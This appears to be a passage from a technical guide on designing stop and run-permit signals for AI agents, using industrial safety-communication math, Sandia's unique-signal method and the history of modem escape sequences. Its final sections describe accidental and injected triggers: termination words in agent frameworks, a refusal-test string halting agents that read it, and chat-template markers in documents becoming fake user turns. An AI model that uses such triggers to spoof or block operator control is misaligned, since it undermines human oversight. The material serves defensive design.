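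OPC UA Safety uses four 32-bit code words to represent the SIL that a provider is capable of, and any two of them differ in at least 21 bits. This is the largest minimum distance that four 32-bit words can have. At each bit position, at most four of the six pairs can differ, which happens when two words have a 0 and two have a 1. The average distance therefore cannot exceed 32 × 4/6, or about 21.3 bits, so at least one pair must differ in 21 bits or fewer. The specification also suggests leaving the SIL 4 code word out of the source code of a provider that is capable only of SIL 3, so that no bug can send it. For the same reason, an agent's own software should not contain the code word for "run".

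Hamming distance matters for addresses too. Alanen and colleagues recommend choosing addresses so that any single-bit error produces an unused one. Agents 12 and 13 are 1100 and 1101 in binary, which differ by only one bit. If a company used only numbers with an even number of 1s in binary, such as 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12, any two agents' addresses would differ by at least two bits.

### All zeros and all ones

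Common faults produce long runs of a single value. A program that crashes after clearing its memory can send zeros, a line stuck at one voltage repeats the same bit, and erased flash memory usually reads as ones. If all zeros meant "run", a crashed server could keep an agent running. If they meant "stop", the same crash would cause a false stop that looked like an operator's order.

A message of all zeros, including its CRC, passes a simple CRC check because zero divided by anything leaves a remainder of zero. The OPC UA Safety specification requires the consumer to ignore any response in which every value, including the CRC, is zero. It also rejects zero as an identifier and replaces a layout signature of zero with 1.

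This is compatible with the rule that zero should mean "stop" after a timeout, because the receiver writes those zeros itself once it has established that the connection has failed. It discards zeros that arrive from the network, since they aren't evidence of anything, and lets the watchdog timer run. Each of the two code words above differs from both all zeros and all ones by four bits.

### A permit for an agent

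A design for the agent that deletes ten records a second can combine these choices. The agent's receiver sends the operator's server a numbered request every 0.8 seconds, and the server answers with a 47-byte reply.

| Field | Size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | 16 bytes | Random ID of the live permit server |
| Receiver | 16 bytes | Random ID of agent 12's receiver |
| Layout signature | 4 bytes | Signature of this list of fields |
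| Request number | 4 bytes | 71,406 |
| Command | 1 byte | 01011010 ("run") |
| Allowance | 2 bytes | 40 deletions |
| CRC | 4 bytes | Computed over all the fields above |

A "run" reply lets the agent continue until 3.5 seconds after the receiver sent the matching request, or until the agent uses up its allowance. These fields do not stop a forger, so a permit that crosses the internet also needs a MAC or signature.

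The earlier design sent one permit a second. This one uses an interval of 0.8 seconds because each exchange crosses the network twice, with delays of up to 0.4 seconds each way. For an agent to stop only after three losses in a row, its watchdog time must exceed three intervals plus 0.8 seconds, which is 3.2 seconds here and would be 3.8 seconds with one-second intervals. With the shorter interval and the added requests, a fleet of 10,000 agents needs 25,000 messages a second instead of 10,000.

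If the server can only answer requests, a "stop" may take up to 1.6 seconds to reach the receiver, long enough for 16 deletions. To avoid this wait, the server can send "stop" immediately with the number of the latest request it received. The receiver then has to accept a "stop" even if it already has an answer to that request. This is safe because obeying "stop" twice has the same effect as obeying it once.

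Suppose the reply to request 71,406 sits in an overloaded queue for five seconds. The receiver discards the reply because it sent the request more than 3.5 seconds ago. The agent never pauses if later replies arrive on time, but if the queue delays them all, the agent's last permit runs out and the receiver ends the agent's process half a second later. An operator who clicked "stop" at the start of the delay would lose at most 40 records.

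If the network delivers the same "run" reply twice, the receiver ignores the second copy because request 71,406 already has an answer. Without this check on the request number, the second copy would allow the agent another 40 deletions, though it would not extend the time limit, which is measured from the request.

If a routing error sends agent 12's reply to agent 13, the receiver's ID does not match, so agent 13's receiver discards the reply and logs the error. If the misrouted reply was a "stop", agent 12 gets another with its next request. In OPC UA Safety, the consumer's ID is mainly a diagnostic aid, because other checks would detect the same errors. Here, however, a single server answers the whole fleet, and request numbers alone would be a weak substitute for the receiver's ID. If 10,000 receivers start counting at random 32-bit numbers, there is a 1.2% chance that at least two start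 at the same one. Those receivers' request numbers would then keep matching, and each receiver would accept the other's permits.

Finally, suppose the agent's machine restarts while a queue still holds 1,000 old "run" replies. If the receiver counted from 1 after every restart, the old reply to request 1 could arrive just after the new request 1 and pass every check. The OPC Foundation requires the receiver to store its last number safely, start from a random number, or use an equivalent solution. A random start is better for an agent on a virtual machine, because restoring a saved copy of the machine also restores the old stored number. With a random 32-bit start, the chance that the first new number matches one of the 1,000 old ones is about one in four million. The restarted receiver keeps the agent halted until it gets a fresh "run". If the operator stopped the agent before the restart,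 the server still holds that "stop" and sends it in reply to the first new request.

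## Calculating how often a corrupted message gets through

A 32-bit CRC has about 4.3 billion possible values, but there are far more possible messages, so some messages must share a CRC. *Estimating Residual Error Probability of Data Communication in Safety Critical Systems* (Srinivasan, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "plumless" and "buckeroo", two eight-byte messages that differ in 22 bits but have the same CRC. If noise flipped exactly those 22 bits, the receiver would accept the wrong word. A designer can't rule out such errors, but can calculate how often to expect them and compare the result with a limit.

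### The residual error probability

The residual error probability is the chance that noise changes a message and the message still passes every check. The usual calculation assumes a binary symmetric channel, in which each bit flips with the same probability p, regardless of its value and independently of the other bits. In an n-bit message, the chance that i particular bits flip and the other n − i do not is pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

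A CRC misses such a change only if the pattern of flipped bits is itself a valid message, as *Some comments about CRC selection for the 5G NR specification* (2021) explains. In arithmetic without carrying, flipping bits amounts to adding the pattern to the message. If the pattern leaves a remainder of zero, adding it doesn't change the remainder that the receiver calculates. The residual error probability is the sum of the chances of all these patterns:

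R(p) = Σ Aᵢ pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, from i = d to i = n

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R(p) | Residual error probability of one message |
| n | Number of bits in the message, including the CRC |
| p | Probability that any one bit flips |
| i | Number of flipped bits |
| Aᵢ | Number of patterns with exactly i flipped bits that the CRC misses |
| d | Hamming distance, the smallest number of flipped bits that the CRC can miss |

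A three-bit CRC is small enough to work through by hand. With the divisor 1011 and four data bits, n is 7. The CRC misses seven patterns with three flipped bits, seven with four and one with all seven, so d is 3. If p is 0.01, then R(p) = 7 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁴ + 7 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99³ + 0.01⁷, or about 6.8 × 10⁻⁶. The receiver would accept a corrupted message about once in every 147,000 messages sent.

### The approximation and when it fails

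A 200-bit message with a 32-bit CRC has 2¹⁶⁸ valid patterns, so nobody can list them all. Finding the values of Aᵢ takes specialised software. A common shortcut assumes that an r-bit CRC misses a share of 2⁻ʳ of all patterns with d or more flipped bits:

R(p) ≈ 2⁻ʳ × (chance of at least d flipped bits)

The chance in brackets is the sum of C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ from i = d to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n.

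Srinivasan and colleagues allow the shortcut only if the CRC's divisor, usually called its polynomial, is "proper". DGUV Test's *Bussysteme für die Übertragung sicherheitsbezogener Nachrichten* (2014), a German guide to testing and certifying safety networks for machines, calls a polynomial proper if R(p) rises steadily with p. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (Doebbert, Beuster and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly different test, that R(p) never exceeds 2⁻ʳ. It adds that the designer should calculate R(p) for every message length in use, because a polynomial can be proper at one length and not at another.

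With a poor polynomial, the shortcut can give a result thousands of times too low. *Fast CRCs (Extended Version)* (2010) discusses a fast 32-bit CRC whose polynomial has four terms, X³² + X² + X + 1. The CRC does not detect an error that flips four bits spaced like these terms, and this pattern fits into a 200-bit message in 168 positions. If p is 0.01, these 168 errors alone give a residual error probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. The shortcut, with d = 4, gives 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹, about 7,000 times too low.

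The shortcut can also give too low a figure for a good polynomial. For the three-bit CRC above it gives 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 6.8 × 10⁻⁶, because the CRC misses one in five of the patterns with three flipped bits, not the one in eight that the shortcut assumes. The 2021 edition of IEC 61784-3 deleted an approximation formula because, according to the IEC, it could produce optimistic results and designers have to calculate the CRC's performance explicitly anyway to prove the polynomial is proper. The edition added tables of results for a 16-bit and a 32-bit CRC so that designers can check their software against them. The shortcut is still useful for a first estimate, but an assessor should ask for the full calculation.

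The German guide gives a cruder formula that never underestimates the probability of an undetected error, whatever the polynomial. It assumes that the CRC misses every pattern with d or more flipped bits, so Aᵢ becomes C(n, i). The result is often too high to be useful.

### From one message to an hourly rate

The residual error rate is the expected number of undetected corrupted messages per hour:

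Λ = R(p) × v × m

Here v is the number of messages per hour and m is the largest number of receivers that can take part in one safety function. The German guide's example uses 360,000 messages an hour, 32 receivers and a residual error probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which gives a residual error rate of 1.15 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. An agent that runs as four processes, each with its own receiver, has m = 4, because any one of them can do harm if it fails to stop.

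A SIL 3 function must have fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61784-3 recommends that communication account for no more than 1% of that limit, as Doebbert and colleagues report, which allows 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one undetected error in 114,000 years. The other 99% covers faults in the devices at the two ends.

Sources disagree on how to apply the 1%. Doebbert and colleagues apply it to communication as a whole, but *Communication PFH* (PS-cE, 2023), an expert's answer on a forum for the industrial network PROFINET, applies it to each connection. The difference matters if an operator's dashboard sends commands to a permit server, which then sends permits to the agent's receiver. Under Doebbert and colleagues' stricter reading, the two connections share a limit of 10⁻⁹. Srinivasan and colleagues list an even lower limit for SIL 3, 10⁻¹⁰, so a safety case should state which limit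 it uses and why.

### A worked example for SIL 3

Suppose a server sends one receiver ten messages a second. Each message is 200 bits long, including a 32-bit CRC with a proper polynomial and a Hamming distance of 6. Nobody has measured the channel, so the designer has to use p = 0.01, the default in both the German guide and IEC 61784-3.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 0 to 5 flipped bits | 0.1340 + 0.2707 + 0.2720 + 0.1814 + 0.0902 + 0.0357 | 0.9840 |
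| Chance of 6 or more | 1 − 0.9840 | 0.0160 |
| Share that the CRC misses | 2⁻³² | 2.33 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Residual error probability | 0.0160 × 2.33 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| Messages per hour | 10 × 3,600 | 36,000 |
| Residual error rate | 3.7 × 10⁻¹² × 36,000 × 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |

The result is more than 130 times the limit of 10⁻⁹, and it exceeds even the budget for the whole SIL 3 function. A single agent would have one undetected error in about 850 years. A company with 10,000 such agents would expect one a month.

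Sending fewer messages would bring the rate within the limit only at about 268 messages an hour, or one every 13 seconds, which is far too slow for an agent with a watchdog time of 3.5 seconds. A 40-bit CRC would meet the limit by lowering the rate to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, if its polynomial were also proper and had a distance of at least 6. The designer could also show that the channel is better than the default.

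| Bit error probability p | Chance of 6 or more flipped bits | Undetected errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.0037 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.001 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |

The last value of p comes from Saha and Huikkola's *Analysis of residual errors and their consequences in CANopen systems* (2013), a study of a network common in vehicles and mobile machines. They argue that analysts usually assume bit error probabilities that are much too high, which has led to unnecessary cost and complexity. They base their own value on published measurements and say that long experience with mobile machines confirms it for average conditions.

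The objection to the default of p = 0.01 is fair, because at that value 87% of the 200-bit messages would arrive damaged. A receiver that stops the agent after three losses in a row would then stop it after four messages on average, or less than half a second. An agent that runs for hours must therefore have a much better channel. The bottom row of the table, 6 × 10⁻⁴⁶ per hour, isn't a believable forecast either, because almost any other fault would be more likely than the one calculated.

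### Limiting errors instead of estimating them

The German guide allows a designer to assume a lower p if a safety-rated controller counts errors and switches to the safe state when it counts more errors than that p would produce. OPC UA Safety also limits errors, but requires no estimate of p. Its receiver tolerates one faulty message but switches to fail-safe values if another follows within a set interval. OPC Foundation's *Probabilistic considerations* argues that a safety function that stays in operation can therefore have no more than about one error per interval.

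The designer multiplies this frequency by the conditional residual error probability, which is the chance that a message passes the checks given that it already contains an error. The OPC Foundation calculated this for its 32-bit polynomial at all relevant message lengths and for values of p up to 0.5, at which every bit is random. The result never exceeded 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. With an interval of one hour, the residual error rate is

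1 error per hour × 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

which is within the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁹. OPC Foundation's *PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link* gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ for the six-minute interval (SIL 2) and 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ for the ten-hour interval (SIL 4). Only the ten-hour interval would meet the stricter SIL 3 limit that Srinivasan and colleagues list.

The calculation has to cover the whole range of p. The OPC Foundation gives a counterexample using message lengths that its protocol does not support. In that example, the conditional probability exceeds 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ by several orders of magnitude and peaks below the highest p, so a designer who tested only p = 0.5 would miss the peak.

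The limit on errors also helps with messages that are intact but out of date. Doebbert and colleagues add up separate rates for corruption, outdated messages, wrong addresses and ordinary messages that happen to look like safety messages. In their formula, an outdated message with an L-bit number gets through with a probability of 2⁻ᴸ for each number that the receiver would currently accept. The agent in the earlier design gets 4,500 permits an hour with 32-bit request numbers. In the worst case, if every permit were outdated and its number effectively random, about 10⁻⁶ an hour would match by chance, a thousand times the allowed rate. But OPC UA Safety counts a wrong number as an error, just like a wrong CRC, so the receiver would stop the agent after two such errors.

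### The price in false stops

A second error within an interval stops a healthy agent. If errors occur at random, on average f times an hour, and the interval is T hours, a fraction 1 − e^(−fT) of them occur within one interval of the previous error. The table shows the resulting false stops for one agent, assuming someone restarts it promptly each time.

| Corrupted messages | False stops a year, 6-minute interval | 60-minute interval | 600-minute interval |
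|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3 |
| One a day | 1.5 | 15 | 124 |
| One an hour | 830 | 5,500 | 8,800 |

With one corrupted message a week and the SIL 3 interval, a single agent would stop wrongly about once every three years, and a fleet of 10,000 would have eight or nine false stops a day. The default interval in the OPC Foundation's *Service interfaces* is 600 minutes, so a designer who needs only SIL 3 and forgets to change it would get about ten times as many false stops.

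A person has to clear each of these stops. The calculation depends on errors being rare, so the OPC Foundation expects an operator to check the installation before restarting it. A company with thousands of agents will be tempted to write a script that acknowledges every error. If one message a minute were corrupt and the script always restarted the agent, the residual error rate would be 60 × 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 24 times the SIL 3 limit.

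OPC Foundation's *Behaviour* recommends starting the receiver only once it is connected to a running server, to prevent some false stops that an operator would have to acknowledge. Malicious stops are harder to prevent, because an outsider who can damage two messages in an hour can halt an agent until somebody attends to it.

### Which undetected errors are dangerous

The residual error rate is calculated as if every undetected error were dangerous, but some would cause a missed stop, some would cause a false stop, and some would have no effect. Which errors have which effect differs between the two designs.

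| What happens to the message | Stop on command | Run permits |
|---|---|---|
| An undetected error removes a restriction. | "Stop" becomes some other command, and the agent runs on. | "Stop" becomes "run", or an allowance of 40 deletions becomes 32,808. |
| An undetected error adds a restriction. | Another command becomes "stop", which is a false stop. | "Run" becomes "stop", which is a false stop. |
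| The receiver detects the error and discards the message. | A discarded "stop" is a missed stop unless the sender repeats it. | The agent continues on its last permit, then stops if no new one arrives. |

The residual error rate is the wrong measure for stop on command, because it leaves out commands that the receiver detects as damaged and discards. If an operator sends one stop command a month, it is extremely unlikely that an undetected error will ever change it. But with p = 0.01, the 200-bit command would have an 87% chance of arriving damaged. Even if the sender repeated it ten times, there would be a 24% chance that all ten copies were damaged, and the agent would then keep running even though the CRC had detected the damage in every copy.

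With run permits, the dangerous errors mostly occur after the operator has stopped the agent. In the earlier design, the server then answers "stop" 4,500 times an hour, and each answer has a small chance of being corrupted into "run". A single false "run" does limited harm, because the receiver asks again 0.8 seconds later and gets another "stop". Saha and Huikkola similarly argue that a single undetected error in a machine's network is dangerous only if one wrong value is enough to create a risk. They calculate that two undetected errors in a row would occur 5.6 × 10⁻²⁵ times an hour in their network.

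A designer can make the receiver wait for two consecutive "run" messages before it restarts a halted agent, which delays the restart by less than a second. This doesn't help with a permit for a single large payment, where one wrong message does all the damage, unless the payment service also asks for a second confirmation. The tiny figure for two errors in a row holds only if the errors are independent.

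### Errors that arrive together

Srinivasan and colleagues cite statistics that attribute 79% of data corruption to single-bit errors. Any reasonable CRC catches these errors. The independent-bit model is least reliable for the remaining corruption, because a spark, a failing memory chip or a software fault can damage many neighbouring bits at once.

A 32-bit CRC with a suitable polynomial detects any single error burst of up to 32 bits, but it can miss longer ones. For the 200-bit messages with an average bit error probability of 0.001, the residual error rate is 5.9 × 10⁻¹³ per hour if the errors are independent. If instead 499 out of 500 messages arrive intact and the remaining one is completely random, the average bit error probability is still 0.001, because half of the random message's bits are wrong on average. The receiver then gets 72 random messages an hour, each with a 2⁻³² chance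 of passing the CRC, so the residual error rate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is almost 30,000 times as high and exceeds the SIL 3 limit.

Bursts can also make false stops more frequent than estimated. If a weekly disturbance lasts long enough to damage two messages, an agent with a one-hour interval stops every week instead of once in three years.

Encryption can turn a single flipped bit into a burst of errors. Many ciphers process data in blocks, and in some modes one wrong bit in the encrypted data makes a whole 128-bit block decrypt to near-random data. If such encryption sits below the safety checks, a tiny error on the cable becomes a large one by the time the CRC checks the message. Modern internet encryption usually rejects altered data before passing anything on, so the receiver would get no message instead of a corrupt one. However, the designer can't rely on that under the black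 channel principle.

Schiller, Judd and colleagues, in *Enhancement of safety communication model*, published a channel model in 2022 that covers this case. It combines independent bit errors with "uniformly distributed segments", stretches of a message in which all values are equally likely. If F is the probability that a message contains such a segment, their upper limit for the residual error probability has two parts:

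- For messages without a random segment, it is the highest value of the ordinary R(p) over the expected range of p, multiplied by 1 − F.
- For messages with one, it is the larger of 2⁻ʳ and R(0.25 + 0.5p), again at its highest over that range, multiplied by F.

The value 0.25 + 0.5p is halfway between the ordinary bit error probability and 0.5. With a proper polynomial, R never exceeds 2⁻ʳ, so the second part is 2⁻ʳ × F. In the example with one random message in 500, F is 0.002 and the limit is 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the same as before. Designers can keep their existing software for calculating R(p), but they need to estimate F, which may be no easier than estimating p.

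OPC UA Safety does well under this model because its conditional probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ holds for every p up to 0.5, which limits how often a corrupted message gets through even when part of it is random. The receiver also counts damaged messages rather than flipped bits, so an error that affects one bit counts the same as one that affects a hundred.

The 2021 edition of IEC 61784-3 notes that its CRC calculation depends on the independent-bit model, but still uses that model. It also requires protocols to be assessed with the extended method, which covers outdated and misaddressed messages as well as corrupted ones. The 2024 amendment added an annex with a broader channel model that covers bursts, which are faults that affect several neighbouring bits at once. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. An assessor can therefore receive a calculation that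 complies with the standard but ignores bursts, and should ask how the result would change if one damaged message in a hundred were random.

### Forgers and faulty software

Even the broader model assumes that nobody chooses the errors to defeat the check. A forger can compute a matching CRC, so a forged "run" always passes, whatever p is. Limiting the number of errors doesn't help, because the receiver detects none. The German guide covers only safety, not security, and considers only closed networks without remote access over the internet, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The relevant probability for forgery is the chance that someone without the key produces a valid MAC or signature, which depends on the cryptography and not on the noise.

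The rates also leave out faults in the software at either end. If a bug makes the permit server answer "run" after the operator has clicked "stop", the server computes the CRC for the wrong message, which then arrives intact. If the agent ends the receiver's process while clearing memory, the stop can fail without any message being corrupted. The OPC Foundation's figures apply only to the communication channel, and the devices that run the sender and receiver have to meet IEC 61508 separately. A stop path on ordinary cloud servers can therefore have a residual error rate of 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and still be far from meeting SIL 3, because nobody has shown that the servers and the halting mechanism stay within the other 99% of the permitted failure rate.

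## Choosing triggers that an agent will not produce by accident

A self-generated trigger is a command that takes effect even though the agent or its own software produced it. For example, an agent might write the restart phrase in a summary, and its software might act on the phrase. Checks for corruption will not catch this. To prevent self-generated triggers, a designer has to choose commands that neither a fault nor a working agent is likely to produce, and decide which sources the receiver will accept them from.

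### Malfunctions are not random

*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) describes safety engineering at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories for a signal that must never arise by accident because it enables something dangerous. The signal is a fixed sequence of two types of event, A and B, which could be short and long pulses or two different digital messages. The receiver checks each event in turn against the sequence. A correct event moves it on a step, and a wrong one locks it in a safe state.

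Spray and Cooper reject the assumption that a malfunction behaves like a series of coin tosses, which would give a 24-event pattern a chance of (1/2)²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, of arising by accident. They write that "unknown and unknowable in no way implies random". Features of the equipment, such as the order of the wires in a cable, the layout of a circuit board or the structure of a program, make some faults much more likely than others, and it is impractical to find out which.

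| Pattern of 24 events | Behaviour of the faulty source | Chance of producing the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern | A and B are equally likely each time | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 23 A's, then one B | A comes up 23 times in 24 | 1.6% |
| A and B alternate | Each event differs from the one before | 100%, once the first event is right |

Spray and Cooper illustrate the alternating source with a live wire that swings between two others, touching each in turn.

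If a source produces A with probability p, independently each time, the chance of a pattern with a A's and b B's is pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ. This is highest when p = a/(a + b), which is the proportion of A's in the pattern. The designer does not know p, so has to assume this worst value. With 12 events of each type, the worst value is 1/2, and any bias in the source makes an accident less likely. A source that produces A 90% of the time would produce the pattern with probability 2.8 × 10⁻¹³.

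The alternating pattern is balanced too, so the designer also has to consider sources in which each event depends on the one before. Let AB be the number of times that B follows A in the pattern, and so on for the other pairs. The worst case is then

P = (AA/(AA + AB))^AA × (AB/(AA + AB))^AB × (BA/(BA + BB))^BA × (BB/(BA + BB))^BB,

where 0⁰ counts as 1. The formula leaves out the choice of the first event, which at most halves the result for a balanced pattern. For the alternating pattern, AB is 12, BA is 11 and the others are zero, so P is 1. A 24-event pattern has 23 pairs, and if it contains six AA's, six AB's, five BA's and six BB's, P is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

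A pattern with balanced pairs can still occur by accident. The sequence ABBA, repeated six times, has equal numbers of A's and B's and almost equal numbers of each pair, but a source that keeps repeating those four events would produce it every time. Spray and Cooper add rules based more on engineering experience than on proof. The pattern should have no period and no end-to-end symmetry, no event should occur more than four times in a row, and any string that appears twice should be short.

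Locking at the first wrong event matters as much as the choice of pattern. If the receiver ignored wrong events and waited for the right one, a random source would need two attempts per step on average and would complete all 24 steps after about 48 events. With locking, the same source has only one attempt at the whole pattern, and its chance of success is one in 17 million.

Automatic resets bring much of the risk back. If a script unlocked the receiver after every failure and a random source made one full attempt per second, the source would make 2.6 million attempts in 30 days, with a 14% chance that at least one succeeded. Spray and Cooper assume a fault might last 30 days when they set the length of patterns for receivers that allow repeated tries, and these patterns have to be much longer than 24 events.

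Even for a well-chosen pattern of n events, nobody can put the chance of accidental duplication as low as the coin-toss figure of (1/2)ⁿ. *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, a later Sandia report, explains why. According to another, *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission*, the chance depends on the other traffic in the channel. Spray and Cooper chose 24 events partly by judgement, to leave room for weaknesses that would make an accident a hundred or a thousand times more likely than calculated.

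### Keeping the pattern out of the path

The calculations assume that a fault has to produce the events one by one. If the whole pattern were stored somewhere, a fault would only have to release it. Spray and Cooper therefore require that nothing between the source and the receiver store any part of the pattern. Equipment on the path may translate an event from one form to another, such as from a digital message to a pulse, but it must handle one event at a time, treat every event alike, and keep no count of them.

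Their test is to ask which points on the path would need an update if the pattern changed. Those points contain knowledge of the pattern.

Storing knowledge of the signal is dangerous even if the complete signal never leaks out. An error-correcting program with a table of expected events could "correct" each garbled event in turn until it had built the signal from noise. Shortened keyboard entry causes a related problem. Spray and Cooper describe a scheme in which a later module expands eight keystrokes into a 47-event pattern. Eight keystrokes can express at most one in 33,000 of the possible 47-event patterns, so nearly all the wrong patterns that would have locked the receiver can no longer reach it.

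A "resume" button on an operator's dashboard usually works the same way, since one click by a person or a script sends a complete stored command. A designer can apply the test by asking what else would need updating if the restart code for agent 12 changed. The answer might include the dashboard, a configuration file, a saved browser form and a page of instructions in a repository that the agent can read. The code could come from any of these without anyone intending a restart.

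Spray and Cooper solve this by keeping the pattern in a separate component, such as a plug-in memory key or a printed bar code, and connecting it only when somebody wants to send the signal. The equivalent for an agent is a restart code stored on a device that the operator plugs in, or written on paper kept in a drawer. This is a lot of trouble for an agent that sorts photos, but reasonable for one that moves money.

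The same reasoning rules out using the real signal in tests and training. Faulty insulation could carry it to the wrong place, or part of the system could store it and still have it when the live equipment is connected. Spray and Cooper recommend a test signal that deliberately breaks the rules for a good pattern. It repeats one A and two B's, then repeats one B and two A's. Together, the two sequences show that the path can carry either event at every position, without giving the system any information about the real pattern.

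Agent systems record almost everything, because developers use logs, transcripts and saved prompts to debug them. If a company rehearses a restart with the live code, an agent may later read that code in a log. Rehearsals should use a code that only test receivers accept.

Cooper warns in *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals* that engineers who apply everyday assumptions to malfunctions can end up with "a false sense of complacency". A team that adopts a long random restart code and then pastes it into a shared document would be an example.

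### Better for restarts than for stops

The Sandia signal enables something dangerous, and any error in transmitting it leaves the system safe. Most agents are more dangerous running than halted, so the method suits commands that restart a halted agent or lift a restriction on it. It is a poor fit for stop commands, because an error in transmitting one would leave the agent running.

Suppose each event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving wrong. With 24 events, 2.4% of genuine attempts would contain an error and lock the receiver. This would delay a restart by a few minutes, but with a stop command, one in 42 emergency stops would fail and the locked receiver would reject another attempt. Sending the pattern could also take almost ten seconds if each event needs its own message, each message takes up to 0.4 seconds, and the sender waits for one to arrive before sending the next. In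 that time, the record-deleting agent could remove 96 records.

A stop command should be short and easy to repeat, and receiving only half of it should not lock the receiver into letting the agent run. Designers should prevent accidental stops by controlling where the command can come from, not by making it hard to send.

For an agent like the one that cools a hospital's medicine store, the stricter treatment should instead go to a command that shuts the agent down without starting the backup thermostat.

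### The modem escape sequence

Forty years ago, dial-up modems faced the problem of commands hidden in text. The computer sent the modem both data to transmit and commands, such as "hang up", over the same connection. To switch from data to commands during a call, the computer sent an escape sequence, typically three plus signs, which could also appear in a file being transmitted.

In *Modem with improved escape sequence mechanism*, a patent for the modem maker Hayes, Heatherington observes that any escape sequence might also occur in the data. The modem therefore accepted the sequence only if there was a full second without data before it and another after it. These pauses became known as the guard time. A computer sending a file would not normally pause there, and a person who typed the sequence would wait for a response anyway.

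Other manufacturers wanted to avoid paying for the patent and built modems that relied on the characters alone. *Escape Methods for Modem Communications* (Gunn, 1995) describes one such sequence, made up of three plus signs, the letters AT and a carriage return. In random data, a given six-character sequence would turn up about once in 280 terabytes, far more than anyone could send over a telephone line. But people writing about modems include modem commands in their text. A 1998 message on a software mailing list, Norton's *Re: bash and max files on Linux*, quotes an e-mail signature that ended with the escape sequence and the command to hang up.

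NIST's *CVE-1999-1228*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, records that modems without a guard time, or with one set to zero, could execute commands that appeared in e-mail subjects, chat messages and network packets. An attacker could put the hang-up command in a "ping", a test message that a computer answers by sending back the same content. The victim's computer copied the command into its reply, and the victim's own modem ended the call.

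Guard time did not prevent every accidental trigger. The mailing-list message also quotes a reader who wondered about people whose connection happened to pause for a second before and after the characters. Another problem was that some remote computers echoed every character they received so that the sender could check it. When a user typed the escape sequence, the remote computer could echo it into its own modem, which then also switched to command mode and stopped passing on data. Guard time is little help against this because the echo repeats the pauses too. *Method of preventing lockup of asynchronous modems* (1991) proposed that the first modem hold back at least one character of the sequence so that the remote computer never had a complete one to echo.

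Pauses would be even weaker evidence with an agent than with a modem. An agent's output stops whenever it waits for a tool or a web page, so it could easily produce a phrase with silence on both sides. Gunn notes that a computer could also hang up a modem without sending text, by dropping a signal on a separate control wire, which the text of an e-mail could not do.

### Trigger phrases in an agent's text

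An agent's output is much more likely than a modem's data stream to contain a trigger phrase, because agents quote, summarise and complete text. A random guess has a chance of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ of matching a random 128-bit code, but an agent asked to copy a log that contains the code will almost certainly reproduce it. Making the code longer reduces only the risk of a lucky guess. A model may also produce a phrase that was common in its training data when the full phrase is not in the prompt, because it can complete the phrase from the opening words.

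Several popular agent frameworks nevertheless use words as triggers. Microsoft's *Termination* says that AutoGen, a toolkit for building teams of agents, can end a run when a chosen text appears in a message. In one example, an agent writes a poem and a critic has instructions to answer "APPROVE" once the writer has addressed its comments. If the critic wrote "I can't APPROVE this yet", a plain text match would end the run. AG2's *Terminating Conversations Between Agents* describes a check that can end a chat when a received message contains the word "TERMINATE". An agent that reviews code written for such a framework is bound to come across the word.

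If an accidental trigger only ends the run early, somebody has to restart it. But if the next program treats the end of the run as approval, it may publish a draft that the critic had rejected.

The string that Anthropic published for testing refusals shows how far a trigger can spread. Anthropic told developers to send it as a prompt, but Frichette explains that it also worked inside other material, such as uploaded documents, tool output and shared chats. Every later request in the conversation also failed unless the application removed the turn containing the string from the history. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding the string to every page of a blog to deter spam written by language models. Claude's safety filter then paused a chat in which Claude read one of the pages. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only inside the HTML tag for computer code, so a developer who had tried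 it in an ordinary paragraph could have concluded that it was harmless.

Such stops are hard to diagnose. In the Wikipedia talk page incident, the logs showed policy violations instead of errors, and *The Refusal String Attack* recounts that the agent's owner first removed its Wikipedia task, which did not help. Anthropic's documentation no longer contains the string, but Anthropic still warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it. Refusals now carry a category and usually an explanation. Any software that halts an agent should record at least that much, along with the text that triggered the halt and where it came from.

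Under Sandia's rule about tests, the string should have worked only in a test account. Sandia's engineers had also rejected a very similar idea from the early 1970s, which was to find a signal that no equipment had ever used, publish it and forbid everyone to build it into anything. According to Spray and Cooper, this "forbidden format" failed because engineers would have had to check whether any part of the system could produce the signal, and because they could not find a pattern that no designer would ever want to use.

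Chat models also depend on forbidden formats. A model reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which software divides text. Reserved tokens mark where each message begins and who wrote it. For example, one marks the start of the user's turn. But manuals, source code and web pages about chat models include the text of these markers. If the software that turns text into tokens converts that text into the real marker, a line in a document can become the start of a user's instruction. Some software raises an error instead, which is safer but can halt an agent because it opened a manual.

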